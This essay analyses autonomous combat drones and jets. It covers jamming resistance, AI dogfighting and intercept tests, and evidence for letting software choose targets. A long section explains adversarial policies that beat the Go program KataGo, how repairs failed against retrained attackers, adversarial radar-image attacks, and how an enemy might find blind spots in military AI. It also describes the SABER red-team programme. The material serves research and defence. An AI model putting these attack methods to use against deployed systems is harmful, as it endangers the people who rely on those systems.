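In March 2026, a Ukrainian platoon commander disclosed a test of a drone with both a cable and a radio. If the cable breaks, the pilot can continue by radio. Having both adds about $60 to the cost of each drone. A backup link also makes sense for a CCA, which could carry a direct radio and a satellite link, although jamming might affect both.

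### How far the results carry over to a jet

A CCA can't use a cable, because at 250 metres per second it would unwind a 15 km spool in a minute. Its range and speed also change what software that guides the last stretch of flight can achieve. An FPV drone is itself the weapon, so guiding it for ten more seconds can complete the mission. A CCA launches missiles, and the AIM-120 already has its own radar to guide it through the final part of its flight. Before launch, a CCA has the harder job of finding an aircraft, identifying it and moving into a position to shoot, and the Ukrainian figures don't measure how well software does that job.

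A jet can have a better radio than an FPV drone. It can use a directional antenna, which is more sensitive toward the controlling pilot than toward a jammer in another direction. If the antenna is 100 times more sensitive toward the pilot, the jammer would need 100 times the power to have the same effect as it would on an equally sensitive signal path. It could instead come ten times closer, because radio power falls with the square of the distance. The advantage shrinks if the jammer is almost in line with the pilot. An enemy can also use much more powerful jammers against a few valuable jets than infantry can carry to protect a truck.

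The targets also differ. A tank is slow and has a distinctive shape on camera, and near the front line its position strongly suggests which side it belongs to. A fighter 50 km away may appear only as a radar track. Friendly and enemy aircraft can mix in the same airspace, and the Patriot shootdowns showed that software can badly misclassify a track.

An FPV drone's attack can succeed even though the drone is usually destroyed, but a CCA also has to come back. If a CCA returned from only 75% of its missions, it would have less than a one in four chance of surviving five of them. Ukraine's long-range attack drones, which fly much of their route by themselves, give some idea of the losses that remain after software has dealt with jamming. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) cites research by RUSI, a London think tank, which found that Ukraine must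 launch 100–150 of these drones at a hardened industrial target for about ten to get through. They cost up to $80,000 each, so the price of one $30 million CCA would buy at least 375. An air force couldn't keep losing CCAs at the rate Ukraine can accept for these drones.

Mistakes by cheap drones matter too. The Russian drone that Katola describes chose its own target and killed three people. But a CCA has a longer reach and more powerful weapons, which could put airliners and friendly crews at risk. A recognition error rate that an army tolerates in a trench attack could therefore be unacceptable in the air.

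Ukraine's experience therefore supports letting a CCA finish an approved attack after losing its link, but is much weaker evidence for letting it look for new targets. None of the percentages should be used unchanged in a forecast for CCAs.

### Protecting the link and the navigation

Engineers can make a link harder to jam by having the radio hop rapidly between frequencies, so a jammer has to cover many of them at once or follow the changes. The radio can also transmit with more power or through a directional antenna. Encryption keeps an enemy from reading messages, and authentication lets the drone reject commands from an impostor, but neither helps if noise drowns out the real signal.

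Two American drones fared differently against jamming. Skydio's X2 used fixed frequencies and struggled against Russian jamming, and the company made more than 30 visits to Ukraine while improving the drone's successor. Shield AI took its V-BAT reconnaissance drone to Ukraine in 2024 with frequency hopping and stronger links. According to CSIS, the V-BAT passed a test against seven powerful jammers, then flew 95 km into contested territory and located an air defence battery for a rocket strike. The account relies on interviews with Shield AI, whose engineers supported the mission, and one successful flight doesn't establish a failure rate. But the V-BAT carried the company's Hivemind software, which CCAs have also used, so it is a closer precedent for them than an FPV drone.

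A drone that loses satellite navigation can still track its position with inertial sensors, which measure its turns and accelerations. An enemy can't jam these sensors with radio signals, but their small errors add up. A good inertial system might drift by one or two kilometres an hour, which would leave a CCA two to four kilometres off course after a two-hour flight home. That may be close enough to find the base but not to land, and the drone could stray outside a narrow corridor where friendly missile crews expect it.

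Cameras can correct the drift by comparing the ground below with stored maps. Ukraine's long-range drones do this while following routes of more than 1,000 waypoints, through a belt of jamming about 60 km wide along the border. Skydio's version worked only below 30 metres at first and later reached 300 metres, far lower than a fighter normally flies. Cloud or open sea could leave a CCA's cameras with nothing to match, so the aircraft would need other aids, such as radar or star tracking.

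Using several navigation methods also helps a drone detect deception. If the satellite position suddenly disagrees with the inertial sensors and the camera, the software can stop using the satellite signal. It must then check whether its remaining position estimate is good enough to continue, and it should require more certainty to fire than to fly home.

Better navigation wouldn't have saved the S-70 if its flight computer had failed. For that case, designers could add a separate safety system, with its own power and position sensors, that ends the flight before the aircraft crosses a set boundary. This could keep a stray CCA out of enemy hands without the need to send a fighter after it. But a false position could make the safety system destroy a healthy aircraft, so the system would need at least as much protection from deception as the navigation it backs up.

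## Software that flies fighters: from AlphaDogfight to the 2026 missile test

A CCA that keeps fighting after it loses its link relies entirely on its own software. Since 2020, such software has beaten a human pilot in a simulator, flown a modified F-16 against a crewed one and used that F-16's own sensor to intercept another jet. But in nearly all of these tests, people had decided beforehand which aircraft was the enemy. An untethered CCA that chose its own targets would have to identify the enemy itself.

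### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one dogfights with guns only. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset 5–0. Against an equally good opponent, it would have had only about a 3% chance of winning all five rounds, so luck is an unlikely explanation, though the trial involved only one pilot.

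The program also had much better information than the pilot. Browne and colleagues, the Air Force officers who criticised tethering, point out that it received the opponent's exact position, speed and direction in real time. The pilot had to judge these by eye. Heron's program also made head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide. Neither side had to identify targets, because the only other aircraft was always hostile.

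### How a program learns to dogfight

Heron and the runner-up, Lockheed Martin, both used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error. Many times a second, the program reads the state of the fight, such as the position and speed of both aircraft, and chooses how to move the controls. The rule that turns each state into an action is called a policy, and it is usually a neural network. The designers award points for results they want, such as getting behind the opponent or scoring a hit, and deduct points for crashing. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected value of this sum:

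r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a hit ten seconds from now is worth about 37% as much as a hit now. A turn that slightly worsens the aircraft's position can therefore still score well if it leads to a hit.

At first the program flies almost at random. It improves over a huge number of simulated fights, often against copies of itself, and doesn't need recordings of human pilots. It can find tactics nobody taught it, but they are only as good as the simulator and the scoring. If the designers deduct too little for the risk of a collision, the program will tend to favor head-on attacks. A program trained only with exact positions has had no practice handling errors in them.

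### The X-62A flights

DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, moved the software into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that a computer can fly it. In December 2022, learned policies flew it against simulated opponents, and in September 2023 one flew it against a crewed F-16. DARPA said the two jets came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at closing speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over at any time, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

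The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory quotes an official who valued the aircraft because each flight produced data for correcting both the algorithms and the models of how the aircraft flies. The work made the project a finalist for the 2023 Collier Trophy, an American aviation award (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

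In May 2024, Kendall rode in the X-62A as it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). He later said the software had "roughly an even fight" with an experienced pilot. The Air Force's press release said nobody on board had touched the controls during the flight. Browne and colleagues found this was wrong. The software flew only set parts of each flight, and humans handled the take-off, the trip to the test area, the set-up of each fight and the landing. The Air Force corrected the release after the officers asked about it.

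The crewed F-16 also sent the X-62A a constant feed of its position. Human operators locked onto the target while the software flew the jet, a test wing spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Sharing positions was a sensible safety measure, since two fast jets could collide if one misjudged the distance. Flying a real jet that close to another is a bigger achievement than winning in a simulator, where a mistake endangers no one. But these flights didn't test finding the opponent, which often comes first in combat and can decide the fight.

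### From shared positions to onboard sensors

Helsing, the German company developing the CA-1 Europa, tested its Centaur software in a Saab Gripen E fighter in May and June 2025. The three flights were mock combat beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors because they can't see each other. Saab says the pilot handed control to Centaur, which manoeuvred the jet and signalled when to fire. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs they switched off the data that command and control normally provides.

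These flights were closer to a CCA's likely job than a gun fight is, because the software used sensor data and a person still decided whether to shoot. Switching off a feed tests whether the software can work with less information. It doesn't test whether the software can handle false information, which can be harder because it may not detect that anything is wrong.

In tests that ended in April 2026, the X-62A found its target without help from the other aircraft. Its software used an infrared pod, which detects heat, to lock onto a T-38 training jet and fly an intercept. The X-62A completed 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). An infrared sensor gives off no signal that could warn the target, and radio jamming doesn't affect it, as TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod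 Used Its AI ‘Brain’* explains.

The tests address part of the criticism the officers had published a year earlier. But the testers had arranged for the T-38 to be there, and the published accounts mention no decoys or other aircraft that the software might have confused with it. The tests also included only 27 intercepts. Even if every attempt succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%, because software that fails that often would still have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding 27 times in a row.

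An infrared sensor also measures direction well but distance poorly. Seen from a jet flying toward them, an aircraft 20 km away crossing its path at 150 metres per second and one 40 km away crossing at 300 both move across the sensor's view at about 0.43 degrees per second. To tell them apart, the jet must change course and measure how the angle shifts, or use another sensor. The Air Force is fitting the X-62A with a radar, which measures distance directly, and plans more elaborate tests in early 2027. Unlike the infrared pod, a radar transmits signals that an enemy can detect, and the enemy can also jam it.

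### The CCA tests of late 2026

Shield AI's Hivemind had flown other jets before it flew several CCAs together. In December 2025 it flew two of the US Navy's BQM-177A target drones in a test that mixed live and virtual elements, according to Shield AI (2026). NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, called this its first fully autonomous mission beyond the visual range of the remote operator. The range here is the drones' distance from their operator, not from an opponent.

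Hivemind first flew on a CCA in February 2026. *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports that a YFQ-44A soon afterwards used both Hivemind and Anduril's own software, Lattice, in one flight. The formation flight that Shield AI announced in November took place on 26 October, according to *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026). That flight and the long-range tactics the CCAs practised show progress in coordinating several aircraft, which the one-on-one dogfights didn't test. It is unclear whether the CCAs found their opponents with their own sensors, whether a human approved any simulated shots or whether anyone tried to jam them.

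The FQ-42 missile launch was a much narrower test. In November 2026 a prototype fired a live AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay over the China Lake range in California (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). The target was digital, so the CCA had no real aircraft to find or identify. Earlier flights with inert missiles had checked the aircraft's handling, its data link to the missile and whether it carried out "operator commands" precisely, according to an Air Force account quoted by Rogoway (2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). That account suggests that a human ordered the launch, but Rogoway doesn't report who did.

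Australia and Turkey have gone further by hitting real flying targets. In December 2025, an Australian MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120. According to Boeing, a crewed Super Hornet tracked the target and shared the data, and an operator aboard an E-7 radar plane authorised the attack. A few days earlier, Turkey's Kızılelma had shot down a jet-powered target after tracking it with its own radar. In both tests, the people in charge knew what the target was before the armed drone took off.

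| Test | Where the target data came from | Who approved shots | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Exact data from the simulator | Nobody; the program fired simulated guns | None |
| X-62A dogfights, 2023–24 | The other jet shared its position | No live weapons | None reported |
| Gripen E, 2025 | The jet's sensors | The pilot, after a cue from the software | Testers cut off one data feed |
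| MQ-28 missile test, 2025 | A crewed fighter | An operator in a radar plane | None reported |
| X-62A intercepts, 2026 | The jet's infrared pod | No live weapons | None reported |
| CCA formation, October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| FQ-42 missile launch, November 2026 | A computer-generated target | Probably a human operator | None reported |

The table shows progress in where the data comes from but much less in testing under interference. The missile launches show that a CCA can carry out a lethal order, which is different from judging whether the order is right.

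### The argument from perception

Browne and colleagues doubt untethered CCAs partly because combat is confusing. A fighter pilot never receives one reliable picture of the airspace. Displays can show friendly aircraft as enemies, enemies as friendly, and aircraft that don't exist, and they can miss aircraft that do. Pilots use experience and context to interpret this conflicting information. They can also notice when they don't understand the situation and look for more information or take less risk.

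The officers think that successes in games have misled people about this. A program playing chess or Go usually knows the exact position and can choose only from a limited set of legal moves, while a program in air combat has neither advantage. The argument about legal moves is somewhat weaker now that the X-62A's software has controlled a real jet through continuous turns and climbs. The argument about information still applies, because the X-62A's dogfights relied on a shared position feed.

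They also argue that simply adding drones won't solve the problem, because more sensors don't give each drone a better understanding of the battle, just as more cameras don't make a better self-driving car. That is too strong a claim when it comes to measuring distance, because two drones 20 km apart can each measure the direction to a target and find its position where the lines cross. TWZ reports that using CCAs as forward infrared sensors is a priority for the Air Force, partly because groups of them would produce better target data. But the drones need a working link to share those measurements, and an accurate position doesn't reveal whose aircraft it is.

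Human pilots and crews are also less reliable than the officers' description suggests, as the USS Gettysburg shootdown showed. Software would be an improvement if it made fewer errors than people facing the same confusing situation, but no public test has compared their error rates in air combat.

### The shortage of combat data

Browne and colleagues also argue that there is too little usable training data. They count only two documented American shootdowns of crewed fighters since the start of 1999, one in 1999 and one in 2017. Much of the military's other data is secret, unlabelled, scattered or out of date. Exercises such as Red Flag don't produce enough data to make up the shortfall, and an enemy may save its best equipment and tactics for a war.

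Simulation can supply far more examples, but only of situations that its designers know how to model. The officers say this excludes much of what matters, such as how radar waves, jammers and several kinds of sensor interact. They also warn that small changes in conditions can make software less accurate, citing a breast cancer detection program whose accuracy fell from 93% to 70% when researchers moved it to another hospital with different lighting, patients and procedures.

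The shortage of data matters less for flying than for identification. Engineers know an F-16's aerodynamics well, so a simulator can produce endless practice in turning and climbing, and test flights can correct its errors. But an enemy's new jammer may emit a signal that nobody recorded before the war. Reinforcement learning can discover tactics that no human recorded, so Browne and colleagues describe it poorly when they write that the most advanced algorithms can only "regurgitate training data in complex ways". However, such tactics don't enable the software to identify whose aircraft it is facing.

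Air forces can also collect more data than the officers acknowledge, at least about their own side. Every exercise lets them record how friendly aircraft look to a CCA's sensors. According to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026), the Air Force has converted six more F-16s to test autonomy and began piloted flights and autonomy tests in the summer of 2026. Software could become good at recognising friends long before it is good at recognising enemies. Designers would then have to make sure it didn't treat every unfamiliar aircraft as hostile, since it might also fail to recognise an airliner or a damaged friendly jet.

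New data is useful only if engineers can put it into the aircraft quickly. Lockheed says integrating the infrared software with the X-62A and finishing ground tests took three months. That is fast for military aviation but slow for a war in which an enemy can change its jamming in days. A small update to existing software might take much less time, though testers would still have to check that it hadn't made something else worse.

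### The comparison with self-driving cars

Browne and colleagues' main comparison is with self-driving cars. Companies had spent more than $100 billion on them since 2010, yet the officers wrote that Waymo and Cruise had not successfully deployed fully autonomous vehicles. They also described a fatal 2019 crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to track a truck crossing the road, although the truck was in plain view for five seconds. They questioned how software that struggles on mapped streets with traffic rules could cope with an enemy who follows few rules.

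That description of the industry was already out of date when it was published in summer 2025. Cruise's owner had stopped funding its robotaxis, but by that spring Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless travel with human driving and found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. The data came from the company, but they cover far more travel than any test of autonomous fighters. Software can therefore learn to perceive a complicated environment well enough to act without a driver.

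Waymo's development still supports the officers' point about data, though. The company could practise driving on real streets for years, with a safety driver ready to take over. It also began in limited areas with detailed maps, and its cars can slow down or stop in uncertain situations. Very few other drivers are trying to make them crash. An air force can practise flying in peacetime, but not against an enemy's real wartime equipment. A CCA also can't stop in mid-air, although it can turn away or hold fire.

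The comparison therefore suggests that software improves fastest where developers can collect realistic data and limit the conditions, and no longer shows that independent fighters are out of reach. For CCAs, this favours routine flying much more than independent attacks. In routine flying, the officers' list of things the X-62A couldn't do is already outdated, because CCAs now take off, cross the country and land without a pilot on board, although a YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026.

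### Manoeuvring and judging

Better flying can make a misidentification more dangerous. Suppose that five of every 100 aircraft a CCA attacks are friendly. If it wins 60% of its fights, it shoots down three of those five, but with better software that wins every fight, it shoots down all of them. A high score in dogfights is therefore no reason to let software choose its targets.

Some jobs mostly require manoeuvring. Army Recognition describes X-62A tests of software that evades missiles, and suggests that fighters could use it for evasive manoeuvres that people had authorised in advance. The software must still detect the missile, but it doesn't need to know who fired it, and a false alarm would waste fuel and worsen the aircraft's position rather than kill a friendly crew. A CCA that has lost its link could use such software without permission to shoot.

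Letting software attack unidentified aircraft requires much more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that it makes an error less than once in N encounters, testers need about 3N encounters without an error. Showing that software matches the Patriots' 2003 record of roughly one friendly aircraft shot down per 20,000 coalition flights would therefore take about 60,000 error-free encounters, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test. Recorded sensor data could supply most of the encounters, but some would have to come from live flights with damaged transponders, missing data and aircraft types new to the software.

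Testers would also need to record how often the software declined to decide, or it could pass by always holding fire. A program that can detect when its information is poor could attack in clear cases and leave the rest to a human, or break off if it had no link. Browne and colleagues consider this ability distinctly human, and none of the tests from 2020 to 2026 has publicly measured it. The question is less urgent for the US Air Force than Browne and colleagues feared, because the service still expects humans to authorise lethal attacks for the foreseeable future, according to TWZ.

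## How a strong algorithm can be beaten: the Go program KataGo

A CCA could hold fire whenever its software had low confidence, but that safeguard fails if the software is wrong with high confidence. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, repeatedly made this kind of error. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games, even though amateurs could beat that opponent. The opponent used an adversarial policy, a way of playing chosen to exploit a particular algorithm's weakness. An enemy could look for a similar weakness in a CCA's mission autonomy.

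### Why average skill isn't enough

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. They capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, using a form of reinforcement learning, the method also used to train the dogfighting programs. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo also searches through possible continuations, and searching more usually makes it stronger.

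Developers normally judge such a program by its average results:

Average win rate = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃ + …

Here each w is the program's chance of beating one kind of opponent, and each p is how often it meets that kind. An enemy who has studied the program can ignore those frequencies and choose the style with the lowest w.

Suppose a blind spot comes up in one of every 10,000 ordinary games, and the program always loses when it does. The blind spot lowers the average win rate by only 0.01 percentage points, so testers are unlikely to notice it and training does little to correct it. But an opponent who can steer 97 of every 100 games into the blind spot wins at least 97% of the time. Flight tests have the same problem, because even 60,000 encounters without an error would reveal little about a manoeuvre that nobody flew in any of them.

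### The 2022 attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) had their attacking program repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker had no access to KataGo's internal settings, but it could check how the network would respond to any position.

Their first attacker used a quirk of the scoring rules to make KataGo end games too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't look ahead. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version. A new attacker trained against that version found a deeper weakness.

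The new attacker leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo looked far enough ahead to play much better than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo took 10 million steps of look-ahead per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

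People can repeat the trick because it is a general plan rather than a memorised sequence of moves. One of the paper's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an enormous head start. The trained program achieved the 97% win rate that Browne and colleagues wrongly credit to amateurs. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *ResTNet* that weaker players can copy the plan too. The plan takes little skill because KataGo doesn't respond properly to a threat that most human players would recognise.

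Beating KataGo by playing well is much harder. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it 2–1 in July 2026 (권, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, 2026). But he had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026).

### Why KataGo didn't notice the danger

When KataGo lost to the ring attack, it typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture. Looking ahead helped only partly, because KataGo judges future positions with the same network it uses for the current one. It may not detect the danger until it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

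David Wu, KataGo's creator, gave a likely cause in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an online article about the Go research. Rings rarely form when KataGo plays itself, so the program has too few examples to learn from, and its experience of ordinary fights between large groups doesn't carry over well enough. Wu thinks this leaves a great many flaws, and that any one attacker will probably find one or two of them.

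A CCA that held fire below 95% confidence would still act on an error like KataGo's. Image recognition can fail in the same way. Browne and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which small stickers on a stop sign made software classify it as a speed limit sign with over 90% confidence.

A separate monitor might do better. Wang and colleagues found a few signals inside KataGo's network that differed clearly between a position with a ring and an almost identical one without. Designers could build a monitor to watch for such signals, but only after somebody had discovered the weakness.

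### Repairs that didn't last

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when the network did little look-ahead. Wang and colleagues then retrained the attacker, using about half as much computing again as the first version had needed. The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different ring.

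Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. They trained KataGo to resist an attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved version, and repeated this for nine rounds. They also built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to see whether KataGo's network design had caused the problem.

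| Defence | Attacker | Attacker's win rate | Look-ahead steps per move | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | Original ring attack | 97.3% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| Practice with ring positions, May 2023 | Original ring attack | 0% | 32 | Wang and colleagues |
| Practice with ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained | 47% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| More practice positions, May 2024 | Retrained | 56% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
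| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Attacker from the last round | 42% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 78% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |

The repairs worked well against attacks KataGo had practised against. After the nine rounds, it lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the earlier attackers. To a human, the new rings looked much like the old ones and were no harder to defend against, but KataGo's training didn't carry over to them. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. An attacker using it won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 steps of look-ahead, and fewer when it searched further.

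Repairs did increase the computing needed for attacks. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games at 512 steps, but in only 4% at 4,096. In that experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. This suggests that a defender who learns of an attack can repair that flaw with fairly little computing.

The best result from 2025 used a network that mixes KataGo's usual design with a transformer. Ju, Wu and colleagues report in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that it cut the original attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. They didn't retrain the attacker against the new network. The test covered 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring, according to Wu and colleagues, and both networks had learned from human games rather than self-play. Retraining the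 attacker made the attack work again on KataGo, so an enemy who adapts would probably succeed more than 23.91% of the time.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still cited the weakness as a known flaw. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* also includes circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with. KataGo has since gained a transformer network of its own. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, from a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but gives no result against a retrained attacker. The 78% loss rate in the 2024 experiment is a reason not to assume that the new design has solved the problem.

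### From the board to air combat

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because building a robust program for it should be easy. KataGo is far stronger than any human, and Go, unlike air combat, has no unreliable sensors or unlimited manoeuvres. They suspect that KataGo's blind spot came from training against copies of itself. A program that faces only opponents like itself may never explore some situations. The dogfighting programs also trained partly in this way.

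Other differences favour the CCA. A Go attacker can play strange moves for most of a game and make up for them with one capture. A fighter that spends minutes in a bad position may be shot down before its trap works, and sensor errors or other aircraft could spoil a long set-up. But a brief blind spot, like the one that makes KataGo give away stones, would be easier to exploit in a fight than one that needs a long set-up. More look-ahead corrects that error fairly well in Go, but a CCA may have only a fraction of a second to choose a manoeuvre.

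In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues also used adversarial policies to beat programs controlling simulated humanoids, which move continuously as aircraft do. Those programs performed below human level, so their failures might have come from a lack of skill. KataGo's losses show that a highly skilled program can fail too, but Go is played in turns on a board. Published accounts of the X-62A and CCA flights don't mention an opponent trained to exploit the software, so those flights don't show that the software would resist one.

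### Deceived radar images

An enemy can also attack the software that recognises targets. Browne and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Bowen Peng and colleagues on synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected as the radar moves. Changes too slight for a person to notice made recognition software misidentify military vehicles such as tanks up to 64% of the time. The researchers didn't need to know how the software worked.

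The 64% is a maximum, and it comes from ground vehicles, not aircraft. Browne and colleagues don't report what the software mistook the vehicles for. If it labels a tank as a different armoured vehicle, a drone may attack it anyway. Altering an image is easier than altering the echoes that a moving radar receives from a real tank, so the success rate in the field could be much lower.

Most demonstrations of attacks on AI have this limitation. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that they took place mostly in laboratories, where researchers had complete control over the data. But crude tricks have sometimes worked on real sensors. Browne and colleagues recount how Marines got past a DARPA surveillance system by walking inside a cardboard box, turning somersaults, or holding branches to look like trees.

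### What a real enemy would need

An enemy that could learn only from encounters would learn slowly. If it needed ten encounters to judge each of 50 possible tricks, it would have to fight 500 times and might lose many aircraft. The Go attacker could play KataGo as often as computing time allowed.

An enemy with a working copy of the software would avoid most of that difficulty. It might recover a copy from a wreck like the S-70's, though encryption could make that copy unusable, or steal one by breaking into the software supply chain. It would still need a realistic simulation of the CCA's flight, sensors and weapons, whereas the Go researchers needed only the rules of the game.

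An enemy without a copy of the American software could study similar software of its own. The program trained to beat KataGo won only 6.1% of games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. People who understood its trick did much better, using it to beat several other leading programs. An enemy might therefore find a weakness in its own combat software and correctly guess that the American software has it too. Wang and colleagues warned that attackers could use an open program to prepare attacks on a secret one.

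Frequent updates would make the enemy's task harder, especially if it couldn't get hold of the new version. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study of software security, shows how much that access matters. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which an AI defender changed a program's code. In one round, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found another way in. An enemy usually couldn't read a CCA's update, but it could still try small variations of an old trick, which was enough to beat several repaired versions of KataGo.

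Varied behaviour could help as well. Suppose a trick beats one mission autonomy program 90% of the time and two others only 5% of the time. If the Air Force divides its CCAs equally among the three and the enemy can't tell which it is facing, the trick works about 33% of the time. But if all three programs share the weakness, as many Go programs did, variety doesn't help. Relying mainly on one supplier's software would also reduce this protection.

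A state that obtained a working copy of the software before a war would probably have the resources to search it for a weakness. Without a copy, it would find jamming and decoys quicker and more dependable, at least until it had faced the same software many times.

### How pilots differ from copied software

An enemy cannot copy a pilot and practise against the copy thousands of times. Pilots also differ in experience and habits, so a trick that fools one may fail against another. They do still fall for tricks, and an enemy can study the tactics that pilots from the same air force share.

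People can adapt after very few examples. Tseng and colleagues note that a person can easily tell a novice how to defend against the ring attack, while KataGo needed many practice games and still lost to new versions of the attack. Shin lost the first game of the 2026 match badly, changed strategy, and won the next two. A pilot who survives a new trick can warn a whole squadron the same day.

Software has one advantage over pilots here, which is that engineers can install a successful repair on every CCA, while retraining hundreds of pilots takes longer and some will forget. But engineers must first discover the trick, and a CCA that has been shot down may leave no record of what went wrong. The pilot controlling a tethered CCA might notice that the drone keeps making the same mistake.

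### DARPA's tests of battlefield AI

DARPA's *SABER* introduces a programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, to test military AI against deliberate attack. It describes earlier research on making such systems robust as concentrating on natural changes in conditions. DARPA wants to build an AI red team, which attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The team will assess autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. CCAs fit that description, though DARPA's published answers to bidders refer to a ground vehicle and a drone with cameras.

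SABER should help answer two questions that the laboratory studies leave open. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the testers will have to consider several sensors at once. This is more realistic than altering one radar image, because a thermal camera may still identify a target that has fooled an ordinary camera. The testers will also get differing amounts of information about the systems they attack, so DARPA can measure how much inside knowledge helps. Keeping the software secret would be a strong defence if attacks rarely work without a copy of it. But if they work nearly as well without one, the Air Force would need to assume that an enemy can find weaknesses in any CCA it meets often enough.

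In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million SABER contract to develop attack techniques and assessment tools. Public descriptions of SABER cover its plans but not success rates. The KataGo experiments suggest that, to make SABER's results useful for CCAs, testers should train a new attacker after each repair and record how much computing, information and practice it needs to win. Replaying the old attack would show only that engineers had fixed the known flaw.

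## One fault in shared software: the YFQ-42A crash of April 2026

A flaw in a CCA's software can come to light without anyone looking for it, unlike KataGo's weakness, which researchers had to train an attacker to find. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A prototype crashed shortly after takeoff from a General Atomics airport in the California desert. The crash injured nobody but destroyed the aircraft. General Atomics attributed it to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026).

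The company stopped flying the YFQ-42A while it investigated with the Air Force. According to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*, engineers changed the software, technical authorities approved the changes, and flights resumed on 20 May, just over six weeks after the crash.

The review traced the crash to an error in the autopilot. No enemy was involved, so this was a fault and not a compromise. The mission autonomy, the separate software that makes the aircraft's tactical choices, also played no part. The YFQ-42A had been flying with another company's mission autonomy since February, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *General Atomics CCA Crashes in California, Test Flights Paused*.

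The public explanation is short and comes from a company that was then competing for a production contract. It leaves out the size of the error and whether the autopilot started with wrong data or mishandled correct data. But the Air Force took part in the review and ordered the aircraft into production the following month, so it presumably accepted the explanation.

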